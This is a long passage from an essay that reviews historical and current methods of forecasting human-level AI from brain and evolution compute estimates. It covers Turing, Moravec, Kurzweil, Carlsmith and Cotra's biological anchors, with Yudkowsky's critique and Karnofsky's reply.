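Even if all this holds, 10^41 FLOP covers only a single run that succeeded. If a fraction p of planets with simple nervous systems go on to produce human-level intelligence, someone repeating the process should expect to need 1/p runs, or 10^41/p FLOP in total. If p is one in a million, the total is 10^47 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt cite Ege Erdil's estimate that allowing for luck could add up to six orders of magnitude, the upper end of which gives the same total.

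Nobody can infer p directly from the Earth's history, because of a selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom described. However rare intelligence is, everyone who asks about it lives on a planet where it evolved. How much evidence human existence provides about p depends on an unsettled question in probability. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, people should reason as if they were chosen at random from all observers of some kind, such as intelligent beings. All of those observers find that intelligence evolved on their planet, whether p is a tenth or one in 10^1000, so finding that it evolved here doesn't favour either value.

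The *self-indication assumption* adds that, other things equal, people should favour theories on which more observers exist. If a theory implies 10^1000 times as many observers like us as its rival does, its odds against that rival are multiplied by 10^1000, and almost no biological evidence could outweigh that. This rescues the argument from evolution but uses almost no evidence about evolution. The assumption also makes it certain that there are infinitely many observers like us, provided that this had any chance of being true to begin with. Shulman and Bostrom recognised that some people would find this objectionable, so they also looked for evidence that works under self-sampling alone.

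The best evidence of how hard a trait is to evolve comes from traits that observers didn't need in order to exist. Suppose one theory puts echolocation on every planet with observers and another puts it on 1% of them. Finding bats on Earth raises the odds of the first theory over the second by a factor of 100, because people could have evolved without bats. The same reasoning applies to clever animals outside the human line. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses still evolved good memories and the ability to use tools. So did crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, and elephants, whose line split about 100 million years ago. Getting from a worm to a tool-using animal is therefore probably not exceedingly hard on a planet like this one.

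In slides on the same argument, Shulman lists the possibilities that this leaves open. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, or the last step to it from a crow or a chimpanzee may be very hard. The wormlike ancestor may also have happened to have a brain design that was unusually easy to extend, in which case its clever descendants all share one piece of luck. NeuroLogica Blog's *Birds Separately Evolved Complex Brains* (2025) discusses newer evidence that the complex brains of birds and mammals arose independently. The shared ancestor would then explain less, but both groups still inherited their neurons from it. They may also have shared later luck, such as the asteroid impact that killed most of the dinosaurs.

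Evolution's search time can be a poor guide to difficulty. Shulman and Bostrom quote an analogy from the economist Robin Hanson in which someone has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about the successes. The three hardest locks should take 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, but in successful attempts they each take roughly 0.2 to 0.3 hours. A lock that normally takes a million years would also take about that long in a successful attempt. Similarly, if human intelligence depended on some very improbable steps, we can infer almost nothing about how improbable they were from the time they took on Earth.

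The timing of evolution on Earth is some evidence of how many hard steps there were. In Hanson's model, the chance that n hard steps finish within a fraction f of a planet's habitable period, given that they finish at all, is f^n. Earth is about four-fifths of the way through its period, so with seven hard steps the chance of finishing this early is 0.8^7, or 21%. With twenty it is about 1%. The model also implies, with high confidence, that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. A forecaster can therefore fairly safely rule out hundreds of hard steps, but a single step could have been arbitrarily unlikely.

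### Does a complex brain mean a hard problem?

People also infer that building an equivalent of the brain would be hard because the brain is intricate, efficient and poorly understood. Kokotajlo argued that these features are "almost zero evidence" of difficulty, because evolution typically produces complex, efficient designs even when a simple, inefficient one would serve human purposes almost as well.

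An observation supports a theory only if it's more likely under that theory than under the alternatives. Suppose that a simple neural network ten times the size of a human brain, trained for ten times as long, would be enough for transformative AI. Kokotajlo argues that human brains would still look the same. A brain that size would use about 200 watts, more than twice what the whole body uses now, so our ancestors could never have fed it. Evolution would have favoured a smaller, more intricate brain whether or not the big, simple one worked. Similarly, birds are complicated because they have to grow from an egg, find food and heal, none of which the Wright Flyer had to do.

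Kokotajlo accepted that a better version of the argument is possible. It has to show that AI needs some particular feature of the brain, and that developers won't work out how to supply it soon after they have enough computing power. His example was learning from little data, which people do much better than neural networks. Developers can partly compensate by supplying more data. Cotra calculated that the language model GPT-3 trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading. Kokotajlo suspected that somebody in 1895 could have made equally plausible arguments about birds' energy efficiency and control in the air. In his view, efficiency turned out not to be necessary enough, and control not difficult enough. His point about efficiency is stronger, since Chanute was already calling balance the main obstacle in 1894 and the Wrights didn't solve it until their 1902 glider.

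If the brain's complexity is almost no evidence of how difficult AI is, it can't show that AI is easy either. That takes separate evidence, and there was more of it for flight. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats each evolved powered flight separately, with quite different wings, which suggests that there are many ways to fly. Human-level intelligence evolved only once, and because of the selection effect, even that one case is little evidence of how difficult it is to produce.

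Human-level intelligence evolved only once, but we'd expect that even if the last step were easy. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that the first species to reach human level may prevent any others from doing so. People have taken over the role of dominant tool-user, and every other human species is extinct, whereas birds didn't stop bats from evolving flight. So this single case doesn't show that human-level intelligence is hard to produce, but it weakens the comparison with flight. Someone in 1900 could look at four kinds of wing and guess that people could build a fifth, but AI forecasters have no comparable set of examples.

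## Computers as powerful as a brain

A single brain does vastly less computation than all of evolution did, so forecasters who took one brain as the threshold expected machines to reach it much sooner than a threshold based on evolution. Most of them asked when a computer would perform as many operations per second as a brain, and some expected intelligent machines to follow soon after. Several of the dates they predicted have passed, and the hardware and the intelligent abilities often arrived decades apart.

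### Turing's billion digits

The mathematician Alan Turing made one of the earliest of these forecasts, but he counted storage instead of speed. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) described an imitation game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. A machine then takes the man's place. In most modern versions, known as Turing tests, the interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person.

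Turing believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program a computer with about 10^9 binary digits (125 megabytes) of storage to play the imitation game well. By "well" he meant that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning.

Turing based his storage figure partly on estimates of the brain's capacity, which ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. He favoured the low end. He thought people used most of this capacity to retain visual impressions and only a very small fraction for higher thinking, so a machine could work with less. He doubted that computers needed to be any faster, since their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

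Turing considered the problem "mainly one of programming". He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people would need about fifty years to write 10^9 digits, provided they threw nothing away. Three hundred people would need only ten years, so the calculation shows that his fifty-year forecast was feasible but doesn't explain why he chose that date. He wanted a quicker method anyway, and suggested building a simple "child machine" and teaching it.

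Engineers supplied the storage early. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, by the roboticist Moravec (1998), puts the memory of a 1990 supercomputer at a billion bytes, eight times what Turing had asked for. The software took much longer. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) had interrogators talk to one witness at a time and decide whether it was human. With the instructions that worked best, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of games, while real people passed in 66%. Turing's forecast required the machine to fool interrogators only 30% of the time.

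The same researchers also ran a harder test, in which the interrogator talks to a person and a machine at once and has to decide which is the person. They released the first results in 2025 and published them with a longer test in Jones and Bergen (2026), *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. After five minutes, interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. In 15-minute games, they chose the newer GPT-5 59% of the time. The researchers had told these models to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without those instructions, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 only 36% of the time and LLaMa only 38%, still above Turing's 30%.

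*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a similar result in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to make imitation harder. In 36 games, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that the judges could tell the difference.

*Who are you?* (2026) points out that the 70% figure was a prediction, separate from Turing's criterion for success, which was that the machine should fool people as often as the man does. The 30% bar is low. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules, won 27% of its games against the online participants in Jones and Bergen's five-minute test. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled 33% of the judges at an event in London. Turing's date was 14 years too early if that result counts, and 23 years too early if the prediction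 required something like GPT-4.

LLaMa's size also suggests that Turing's storage figure was too low. Its 405 billion parameters take up about 6.5 × 10^12 binary digits at 16 bits each, which is 6,500 times his figure and well inside the range he cited for the whole brain. Somebody might still write a much smaller program that plays as well, but the programs that have beaten people so far are very large.

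### From the retina to the whole brain

Hans Moravec, who worked on robot vision at Stanford and then Carnegie Mellon, thought Turing's successors had badly underestimated the speed they needed. He estimated the brain's processing from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its job is unusually well understood and robots have to do something similar. Moravec's 1998 calculation has four steps:

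1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each reporting edges or motion in one patch of the image.
2. The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes ten million detections a second.
3. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions a second.
4. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching the brain takes 10^14 instructions a second.

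This method is better than counting neurons and guessing what each one computes. It measures how much computing an engineered program needs for the same job, so it estimates the threshold and the performance gap (B and k) together. But the program in step 3 does only part of what a retina does, and step 4 assumes the rest of the brain resembles the retina.

Step 4 also depends on whether one scales by neuron count or by volume, which can change the estimate by two orders of magnitude. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec used neuron count and got 10^13. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. In 1998 he put the number of neurons at 100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, a ratio of only 1,000, which would give 10^12.

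Moravec checked his estimate against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions to examine one position, so Deep Blue did the equivalent of about 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and concluded that the match supported his estimate.

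Deep Blue's match against Kasparov supports Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power very weakly, because nobody had measured how efficiently Kasparov's brain used that power for chess. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's dialogue, Christiano reported that modern chess algorithms could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the computing the winner used. If a similar saving applied to Deep Blue, Kasparov's efficiency would have to be one in 1,500 for the estimate to hold, and Moravec could have called that plausible too.

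### Moravec's changing dates

Moravec described in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) how his expectations had changed since the early 1970s. The table combines his account with the dates in his earlier writing.

| When he made it | Operations per second | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked microprocessors, built with an Apollo-scale effort | About 1984 |
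| Late 1970s | 10^12 | Supercomputer, with as much effort as the weapons labs made | About 2000 |
| 1988 | 10^13 | $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 |
| 1988 | 10^13 | $1,000 personal computer | By 2030 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | Cheap machines, about $1,000 | 2020s |
| 2004 | 10^14 | $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

His first two dates depended on projects that no government started, so scoring them as misses would be unfair. By the mid-1980s he no longer expected anyone to build a supercomputer for AI, and he began asking when ordinary buyers could afford enough computing power.

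Between 1988 and 1998, Moravec raised his estimate of the computing power needed to match a brain tenfold, but he didn't change the date by which he expected personal computers to reach it. The higher threshold would normally have added about five years, but he also assumed faster growth. He estimated that computer performance had doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every 12 months in the late 1990s. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he noted that high-end personal computers were just reaching 10^9 instructions a second, five orders of magnitude short of his target. They would close that gap by 2017 if performance doubled every 12 months, by 2025 at 18 months, and by 2033 at 24 months, so "the 2020s" was a sensible forecast.

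### Did he predict AI by 2010?

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, an imaginary Moravec predicts in 1988 that strong AI (roughly what people now call AGI) will arrive in about 2010, because supercomputers will then perform 10^13 operations a second. If the real Moravec made that forecast, it was badly wrong.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's dialogue, Christiano called its account of Moravec's forecast uncharitable and probably a misreading. He quoted the hardware dates in *Mind Children*, 2010 for a supercomputer and 2030 for a personal computer, and read Moravec as expecting transformative effects somewhere between them, with broad error bars. The writer Gwern Branwen made a similar point about Moravec's 1998 paper, which treated cheap hardware as a prerequisite and didn't commit to how long the remaining research would take. Kokotajlo skimmed *Mind Children* and found that it forecast brain-equivalent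 personal computers in 40 years and machines that surpass people in every important way within 50, or by 2038.

Yudkowsky answered that Moravec may have updated his argument in the decade between the 1988 book and the 1998 paper, as the earlier date began to look less likely. That's possible, but Moravec's own recollection makes it less convincing. He recalled that by the mid-1980s, before the book came out, he already thought an AI supercomputer unlikely. In 1998 he asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million machine to make one artificial human when millions of real ones were available. Someone who reasoned that way wouldn't expect strong AI as soon as the first $10 million machine was fast enough.

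So 2010 probably wasn't Moravec's date. Yudkowsky's main criticism still applies, because Moravec had no good way to estimate how long the software would take. He argued in 1998 that AI performance tends to improve as fast as researchers get better hardware. That gives a date only if the design lag is short, which he supported mostly with examples from robot vision, speech recognition and chess.

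### Kurzweil's figures and Carlsmith's range

The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave more precise dates for both hardware and ability. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he estimated the brain's computing power at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he used 10^16 as a conservative figure for reproducing what the brain does. He expected supercomputers to reach it early in the 2010s and $1,000 of hardware to do so around 2020.

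For the software, Kurzweil expected researchers to learn the brain's methods by scanning it in ever greater detail. He expected machines to pass the Turing test by 2029, and in 2002 he had already bet $20,000 on that date against the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, under rules that include two-hour interviews.

Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, looked at this kind of estimate much more thoroughly. He used four methods.

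- The mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to model the brain's signalling. He took 10^14 to 10^15 synapses (the connections between neurons), 0.1 to 1 signals per second through each, and 1 to 100 FLOP per signal. Multiplying the low figures gives 10^13 FLOP/s, and the high ones give 10^17.
- The functional method scales up from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, as Moravec did with the retina. Carlsmith also compared image-recognition systems with the visual cortex.
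- The limit method uses the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit of information. At body temperature, 20 watts pays for at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second, which gives a rough ceiling on the brain's FLOP/s.
- The communication method compares how much information moves around a brain and a computer. He thought this one was the least developed.

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software, and that there was less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10^21. He stressed that the software might be very hard to create. His mechanistic range is wide enough to include Kurzweil's figures and both of Moravec's later ones. (Simulating each neuron's chemistry in detail could take far more.)

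### When the hardware arrived

Supercomputers have passed all of these figures except Carlsmith's 10^21. The Chinese machine LineShine led the June list of the world's fastest supercomputers at 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s (TOP500, 2026), 22 times the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range.

It is harder to determine when computers as powerful as a brain become cheap. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) prices Nvidia's B200 chip at $40,000, or about $18 per trillion 16-bit FLOP/s in 2025, and finds that this price falls by 30% a year. At that rate, $1,000 buys ten times as much computing power every six and a half years. The last column of the table extends the trend backwards and forwards from 2025.

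| FLOP/s | Who used it | First supercomputer | $1,000 of data-centre chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Moravec, 1988 | 2002 | About 2020 |
| 10^14 | Moravec, 1998 | 2005 | About 2027 |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 2008 | About 2033 |
| 10^16 | Kurzweil, 2005 | 2011 | About 2040 |
| 10^17 | Top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range | 2018 | About 2046 |

In the table, an instruction, a calculation and a FLOP count as the same thing, which is only roughly true. The supercomputer dates are also based on 64-bit arithmetic, which is more demanding than the 16-bit arithmetic used for the price column.

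Moravec forecast that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10^13 operations per second before 2010. He was right by 2004: he mentions that Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured them at over 10^13. Yudkowsky credits Moravec with nearly getting the date right, but he puts the first 10^13 machine in 2008, which was actually the year of the first 10^15 machine.

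Ordinary buyers got more computing for their money than the table suggests, because data-centre chips carry high profit margins. *Benchmarking Contemporary Deep Learning Hardware and Frameworks* (2019) lists a consumer graphics card from September 2018, the RTX 2080 Ti, at 1.34 × 10^13 FLOP/s. It sold for $1,000 to $1,200. Its speed represents a doubling every 16 months from the 10^9 of a good personal computer in 2000, close to the pace Moravec had expected. The card's separate circuits for 16-bit matrix arithmetic, the main operation in neural networks, had a rated peak of about 10^14 FLOP/s.

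$1,000 first bought Moravec's 10^14 between 2018 and 2027, depending on the chip and the kind of arithmetic. Much of the gain came from switching to graphics cards, which perform many simple calculations at once but can't run every kind of program that fast. That limit hardly matters for AI. Moravec's forecast of 10^14 in the 2020s was about right, and his 1988 forecast of 10^13 by 2030 was about a decade too late.

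Kurzweil was right about supercomputers, which reached 10^16 FLOP/s in 2011, but his date for cheap hardware was roughly twenty years too early. Epoch AI's figure for the best chip per dollar, Google's TPU v6e, is more favourable to him. At 16-bit precision, $1,000 of it provides about 2.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s. That is still 44 times less than Kurzweil expected by 2020, and at Epoch AI's growth rate of 49% a year, hardware would take more than nine years to reach his figure.

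*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while their release prices doubled about every five. Together, these trends imply that speed per dollar doubled every two years. That agrees with a 30% annual fall in the price of computing, and is half the rate of improvement that Moravec saw in the late 1990s. Extrapolating the speed of the best chip without accounting for its price would have predicted cheap brain-equivalent machines much too soon.

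### What machines did with it

In 2000 Moravec made a forecast that tests the link between hardware and ability unusually well. He thought that perhaps by 2010 there would be "universal robots" as big as people that could be programmed for almost any simple chore. Their lizard-like minds would run at 5 × 10^9 instructions a second. Personal computers passed that speed well before 2010, but the robots didn't appear. In late 2026 robots are still well behind people at ordinary housework in unfamiliar homes. Moravec correctly expected robot vacuum cleaners to be an early success, but he thought they would quickly lead to robots that dust, tidy up and put things away.

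Software has advanced further than robots. Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the highest peaks. He expected the flood to cover the peaks "within another half century", or by about 2048. AI systems now prove new theorems and write software, which fits his ordering. Hand-eye coordination remains difficult, and he was right that handling objects would be harder than chess. But AI systems can already pass for people in typed conversation, which is at least part of social interaction, so he was probably wrong to rank conversation as hard as handling objects.

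Running a model that passes the Turing test takes little computing power by these standards. A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), so LLaMa needs about 8 × 10^11 operations per token. At ten tokens a second, which is faster than people talk, that comes to 8 × 10^12 operations a second, slightly less than Moravec's 1988 figure for the brain. A supercomputer of 2002 was fast enough to run the model at this speed, although training it took far more computation. Moravec had anticipated this to some extent, suggesting that factories might train robots on supercomputers with 1,000 times the power of the robots' own computers.

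His economic argument held up less well. He thought human-like machines would make sense only once a computer as powerful as a brain cost about $1,000, because a person is cheaper than a supercomputer. But companies share expensive chips among many users, and they spent enormous sums on AI long before the price fell that far.

| Forecast | Hardware | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Turing: imitation game in about 2000 | Right, on his own storage figure | Early by 14 to 23 years |
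| Moravec, 1988: supercomputer before 2010, personal computer by 2030 | Right | Machines better than people by 2038: not yet due |
| Moravec, 1998: cheap machines in the 2020s | About right | All human skills by about 2048: not yet due |
| Moravec, 2000: universal robots perhaps by 2010 | Right | Early by at least 16 years |
| Kurzweil: $1,000 machine around 2020, Turing test by 2029 | Early by about 20 years | Not yet due, but machines already pass short tests |

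Kurzweil may turn out to be right about the Turing test, even though he was far too optimistic about cheap hardware. He would deserve some credit for the date but not for his reasoning, because he expected software based on detailed study of the brain, and the models that fooled Jones and Bergen's interrogators learned mostly from text.

### Was AI short of hardware or ideas?

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and was Moravec's adviser at Stanford, thought AI needed new ideas rather than faster computers. Moravec recalled that McCarthy wrote in many essays that existing computers were powerful enough, and joked that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. In the 2000s, McCarthy still held that the computers of thirty years earlier would have been fast enough if people had known how to program them. Turing had held much the same view.

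Moravec replied that researchers had never had the chance to find out what faster computers could do. AI programs ran at about a million instructions a second from 1960 to 1990, although computers in general improved enormously. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) explained that AI budgets fell as fast as computer prices, so researchers went from using $10 million machines in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Once researchers' computers began to improve in the 1990s, programs started to read text and recognise speech, and robots drove across the country.

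The timing fits Moravec's explanation, but by the 1990s researchers also had thirty more years of ideas. Separating the effects of hardware and ideas requires running old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones. Christiano described a chess experiment of this kind in the discussion of Yudkowsky's dialogue. Modern algorithms would have cut the computing needed to win the 1995 championship about 50-fold, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of that computing by far more than 1,000-fold. This favours Moravec's explanation, but Christiano added that software looks far more important if the goal is to play at the level of 2015, because the old programs can't make good use of that much computing.

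ELIZA is an extreme example of the same problem because it has no way of using extra speed. Computers are many millions of times faster than they were in the 1960s, but ELIZA still won only 17% of its games in Jones and Bergen's 15-minute test. Mark Xu, another participant in the chess discussion, suggested that each algorithm improves with more computing up to a point, and that new algorithms matter largely because they raise that point. On this view, better hardware makes further progress possible, but someone still has to find an algorithm that can use it.

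Recent progress in language models seems to favor McCarthy's side. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of performance, and all three imply that this requirement halves every six to eight months. One estimate comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which takes the falling price of reaching a given benchmark score and divides out the effect of cheaper hardware. This leaves a threefold improvement a year from algorithms, compared with 1.4-fold from hardware prices falling 30% a year.

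However, researchers need a lot of computing to discover which algorithms work. In the comments on Yudkowsky's dialogue, Shulman argued that more computing helps directly and also lets people run more experiments and develop methods that only work at large scale. Algorithms have therefore improved partly because hardware has. He also noted that computing had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human effort going into AI had grown by only a few.

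McCarthy's stronger claim, that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough, looks very unlikely. On a computer that does a million operations a second, LLaMa would take more than nine days to produce one token, which is far too slow for a five-minute Turing test. A much more efficient program might exist, but it would have to do the same job with millions of times less computation, and nobody has found anything close in seventy years of AI research.

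## Training compute and the biological anchors forecast

A supercomputer from 2002 was fast enough to run LLaMa as a chatbot, but at 10^13 FLOP/s, training the model would have taken about 120,000 years. Moravec and Kurzweil mostly tried to forecast when a computer could run something like a brain, whereas Ajeya Cotra, in her 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast when somebody could afford to train one. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that she also extrapolated effective compute, so her forecast allowed for better algorithms.

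For her forecast, she estimated how much training compute transformative AI would need if developers had to use 2020 algorithms, and then estimated when someone could first afford that much.

### Six guesses at the requirement

Cotra put most of her weight on three "neural network" anchors, which assume that developers scale up the kind of network they already had. Cotra calculated them like this:

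1. The model runs at about 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times her central estimate for the brain.
2. At human speed, a network of the usual kind performs very roughly 30 FLOP per parameter per second, so the model has about 3 × 10^14 parameters. That is similar to the number of synapses in a brain.
3. Her median for the training data that a model this size needs was about 22 trillion data points.
4. Each data point lasts for some amount of time, which she called the effective horizon length. It is roughly how much experience the model needs before the training process can tell whether it did well.

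Training compute is the FLOP/s multiplied by the horizon length and the number of data points. If each data point lasts 30 seconds, the total is 10^16 × 30 × 2.2 × 10^13, or about 7 × 10^30 FLOP. If each lasts eight hours, the total is nearly a thousand times as large.

The horizon length was her biggest source of uncertainty, and she thought anything from a second to several years was plausible. A model that answers customer service calls gets useful feedback on almost every word, so its horizon can be very short. But she thought a transformative model might have to master new skills quickly, as people do. Training it to do that might require a huge number of practice runs at learning something, each lasting months.

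The genome anchor uses the size of the human genome, about 750 million bytes, as the number of parameters. It assumes long horizons, but a model with that many parameters needs far less data than a brain-sized network. Training on ten data points per parameter, with each data point lasting 15 months, would take about 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Cotra was sceptical because nobody knew how to build a network that does so much computation with so few parameters. She also calculated that if the anchor were right, about $2 million would have been enough to train a mouse-sized model to pick up new video games in minutes. Several groups had tried to build fast learners, but none had achieved this.

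The other two anchors are the computation of a human lifetime and that of all nervous systems in evolution.

| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
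| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | — | 10% |

The weights are her own judgements. She considered the long-horizon network a slightly pessimistic default, and thought there was an 80% chance that it or something that needed less compute would work.

### From the requirement to a date

Cotra extrapolated three trends. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, with spending then doubling every two years until it approached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. She expected a dollar to buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025 and the price of computation to halve every two and a half years. She also expected better algorithms to halve the amount of computation required every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor.

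A rough version of the calculation uses only the medium-horizon network. This shortcut is reasonable because the three anchors that require less compute have a combined weight of 35%, and adding half of the medium anchor's 30% brings the total to 50%. In 2025, a billion dollars buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP. By then, algorithmic progress has cut the requirement from 3 × 10^34 to about 5 × 10^33 FLOP, which leaves a gap of seven orders of magnitude. The three trends together narrow the gap by a factor of 2.6 a year, so it closes after 17 years, in 2042.

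Cotra's full model gives a later date, partly because each anchor is a wide distribution and partly because she expected the gains from algorithms to run out. Astral Codex Ten reports the model's results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. These are dates by which someone could afford the training run, and building the model might take longer. Her overall median was about 2050.

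### The lifetime threshold

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to check. It starts from the computation a brain performs in about 32 years, which is 10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

Cotra didn't expect 10^24 FLOP to be enough. She put the median a thousand times higher because AI systems learned much more slowly than people. AlphaStar, for example, had practised StarCraft for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language, which a model has to learn. She also argued that if the requirement were near 10^24, some company would probably have met it already, since AlphaStar had cost only about $1 million. So she ruled out anything below AlphaStar's 10^23 and gave less weight to anything below 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and helps explain why her final median was 10^28.

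Training runs passed 10^24 FLOP within two years of her report. Training a language model takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft and Nvidia announced in October 2021, had 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion tokens, for a total of about 9 × 10^23 FLOP. Google's PaLM, announced in April 2022, had 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens, for a total of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. OpenAI trained GPT-4 later that year. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, the training run used about 24,000 chips with a combined peak of 7.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At two-fifths of that peak, the chips performed a human lifetime of computation every four days. The whole run took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or twenty lifetimes.

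PaLM could explain jokes and solve more than half of a standard set of primary-school maths problems. It couldn't do an adult's job, so 10^24 FLOP was clearly not enough for that with the algorithms of 2022. GPT-4 wrote usable code and often passed as human in Jones and Bergen's Turing test. By mid-2024 the best models could do many software and research tasks that take a skilled person half an hour. In early 2026, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* put the limit at tasks that take between an hour and a day. By late 2026 models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

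This result shows that a machine does not match an adult as soon as it has done a lifetime's computation. Kokotajlo's forecaster expected AI to follow some years after the threshold and may still be right, because less than five years have passed since PaLM and the lag for flight was roughly a decade. The crossing date is also uncertain, because Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, implies a lifetime total between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP. AlphaStar had passed the bottom of that range by 2019. Epoch AI projected that the largest training run of 2025 would take about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the top.

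Still, the lifetime anchor of 10^24 FLOP was a reasonable guide to when AI would become interesting. Language models went from curiosities to products used by hundreds of millions of people while training compute rose from about a third of that amount to a few dozen times it. The evolution anchor would have given a forecaster no reason to expect anything special in those years.

### Yudkowsky's objection

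Yudkowsky's argument in his 2021 dialogue goes beyond the comparison with the brain's 20 watts. He thinks there is no stable ratio between a brain's FLOP and a machine's, because the ratio depends on a design that nobody has yet. He therefore denies that anyone can estimate k in the formula before seeing the machine.

He also thought 2050 was too late a forecast because he expected new methods to change what an AI needs. If the existing methods needed thirty more years of growth in computing, somebody would probably find better ones first.

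In the dialogue, an imaginary Open Philanthropy spokesman says the same method would have pointed to about 2050 in earlier years too, and offers this as a sign that the method is stable. Yudkowsky replies that when AGI is only two years away, someone will still be publishing biological estimates that put it 30 years away.

Astral Codex Ten illustrates the objection with a Victorian scientist who tries to forecast space travel from the growth of ships. It considers the reply that AI is different because some known methods would work with unlimited computation. For instance, a program could play perfect Go by searching every possible game. Better algorithms would then only reduce the computation needed, and Cotra had already included a trend for that. But by the same logic, the Victorian could say that a long enough ship, stood on its end, would let people climb into space. The existence of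 a method that works with unlimited resources doesn't show that anyone will reach the goal by gradually making that method more efficient.

One of Cotra's updates illustrates Yudkowsky's worry. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that developers had been training language models that were too big on too little data. Correcting this gave better models for the same money. But Cotra had used the brain to fix the size of her model, and a model of that size now seemed to need more data, so she counted the discovery as a reason for longer timelines. A reader of her update rightly found this strange, since a cheaper way to train good models ought to bring AI closer. The result lengthens timelines only if the machine must have as many parameters as Cotra's calculation gave it, and the comparison with the brain was the only reason to think so.

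### The replies

Karnofsky replied that most of the critique targeted assumptions that Cotra's report explicitly doesn't make. In his view, she wasn't claiming that developers would build AI by training a brain-sized network with 2020 methods, or that AI would arrive as soon as they could afford to do so. This is consistent with his argument that the method bounds timelines without pinpointing them. His reading of the report is fair, but it doesn't defend the headline median of 2050.

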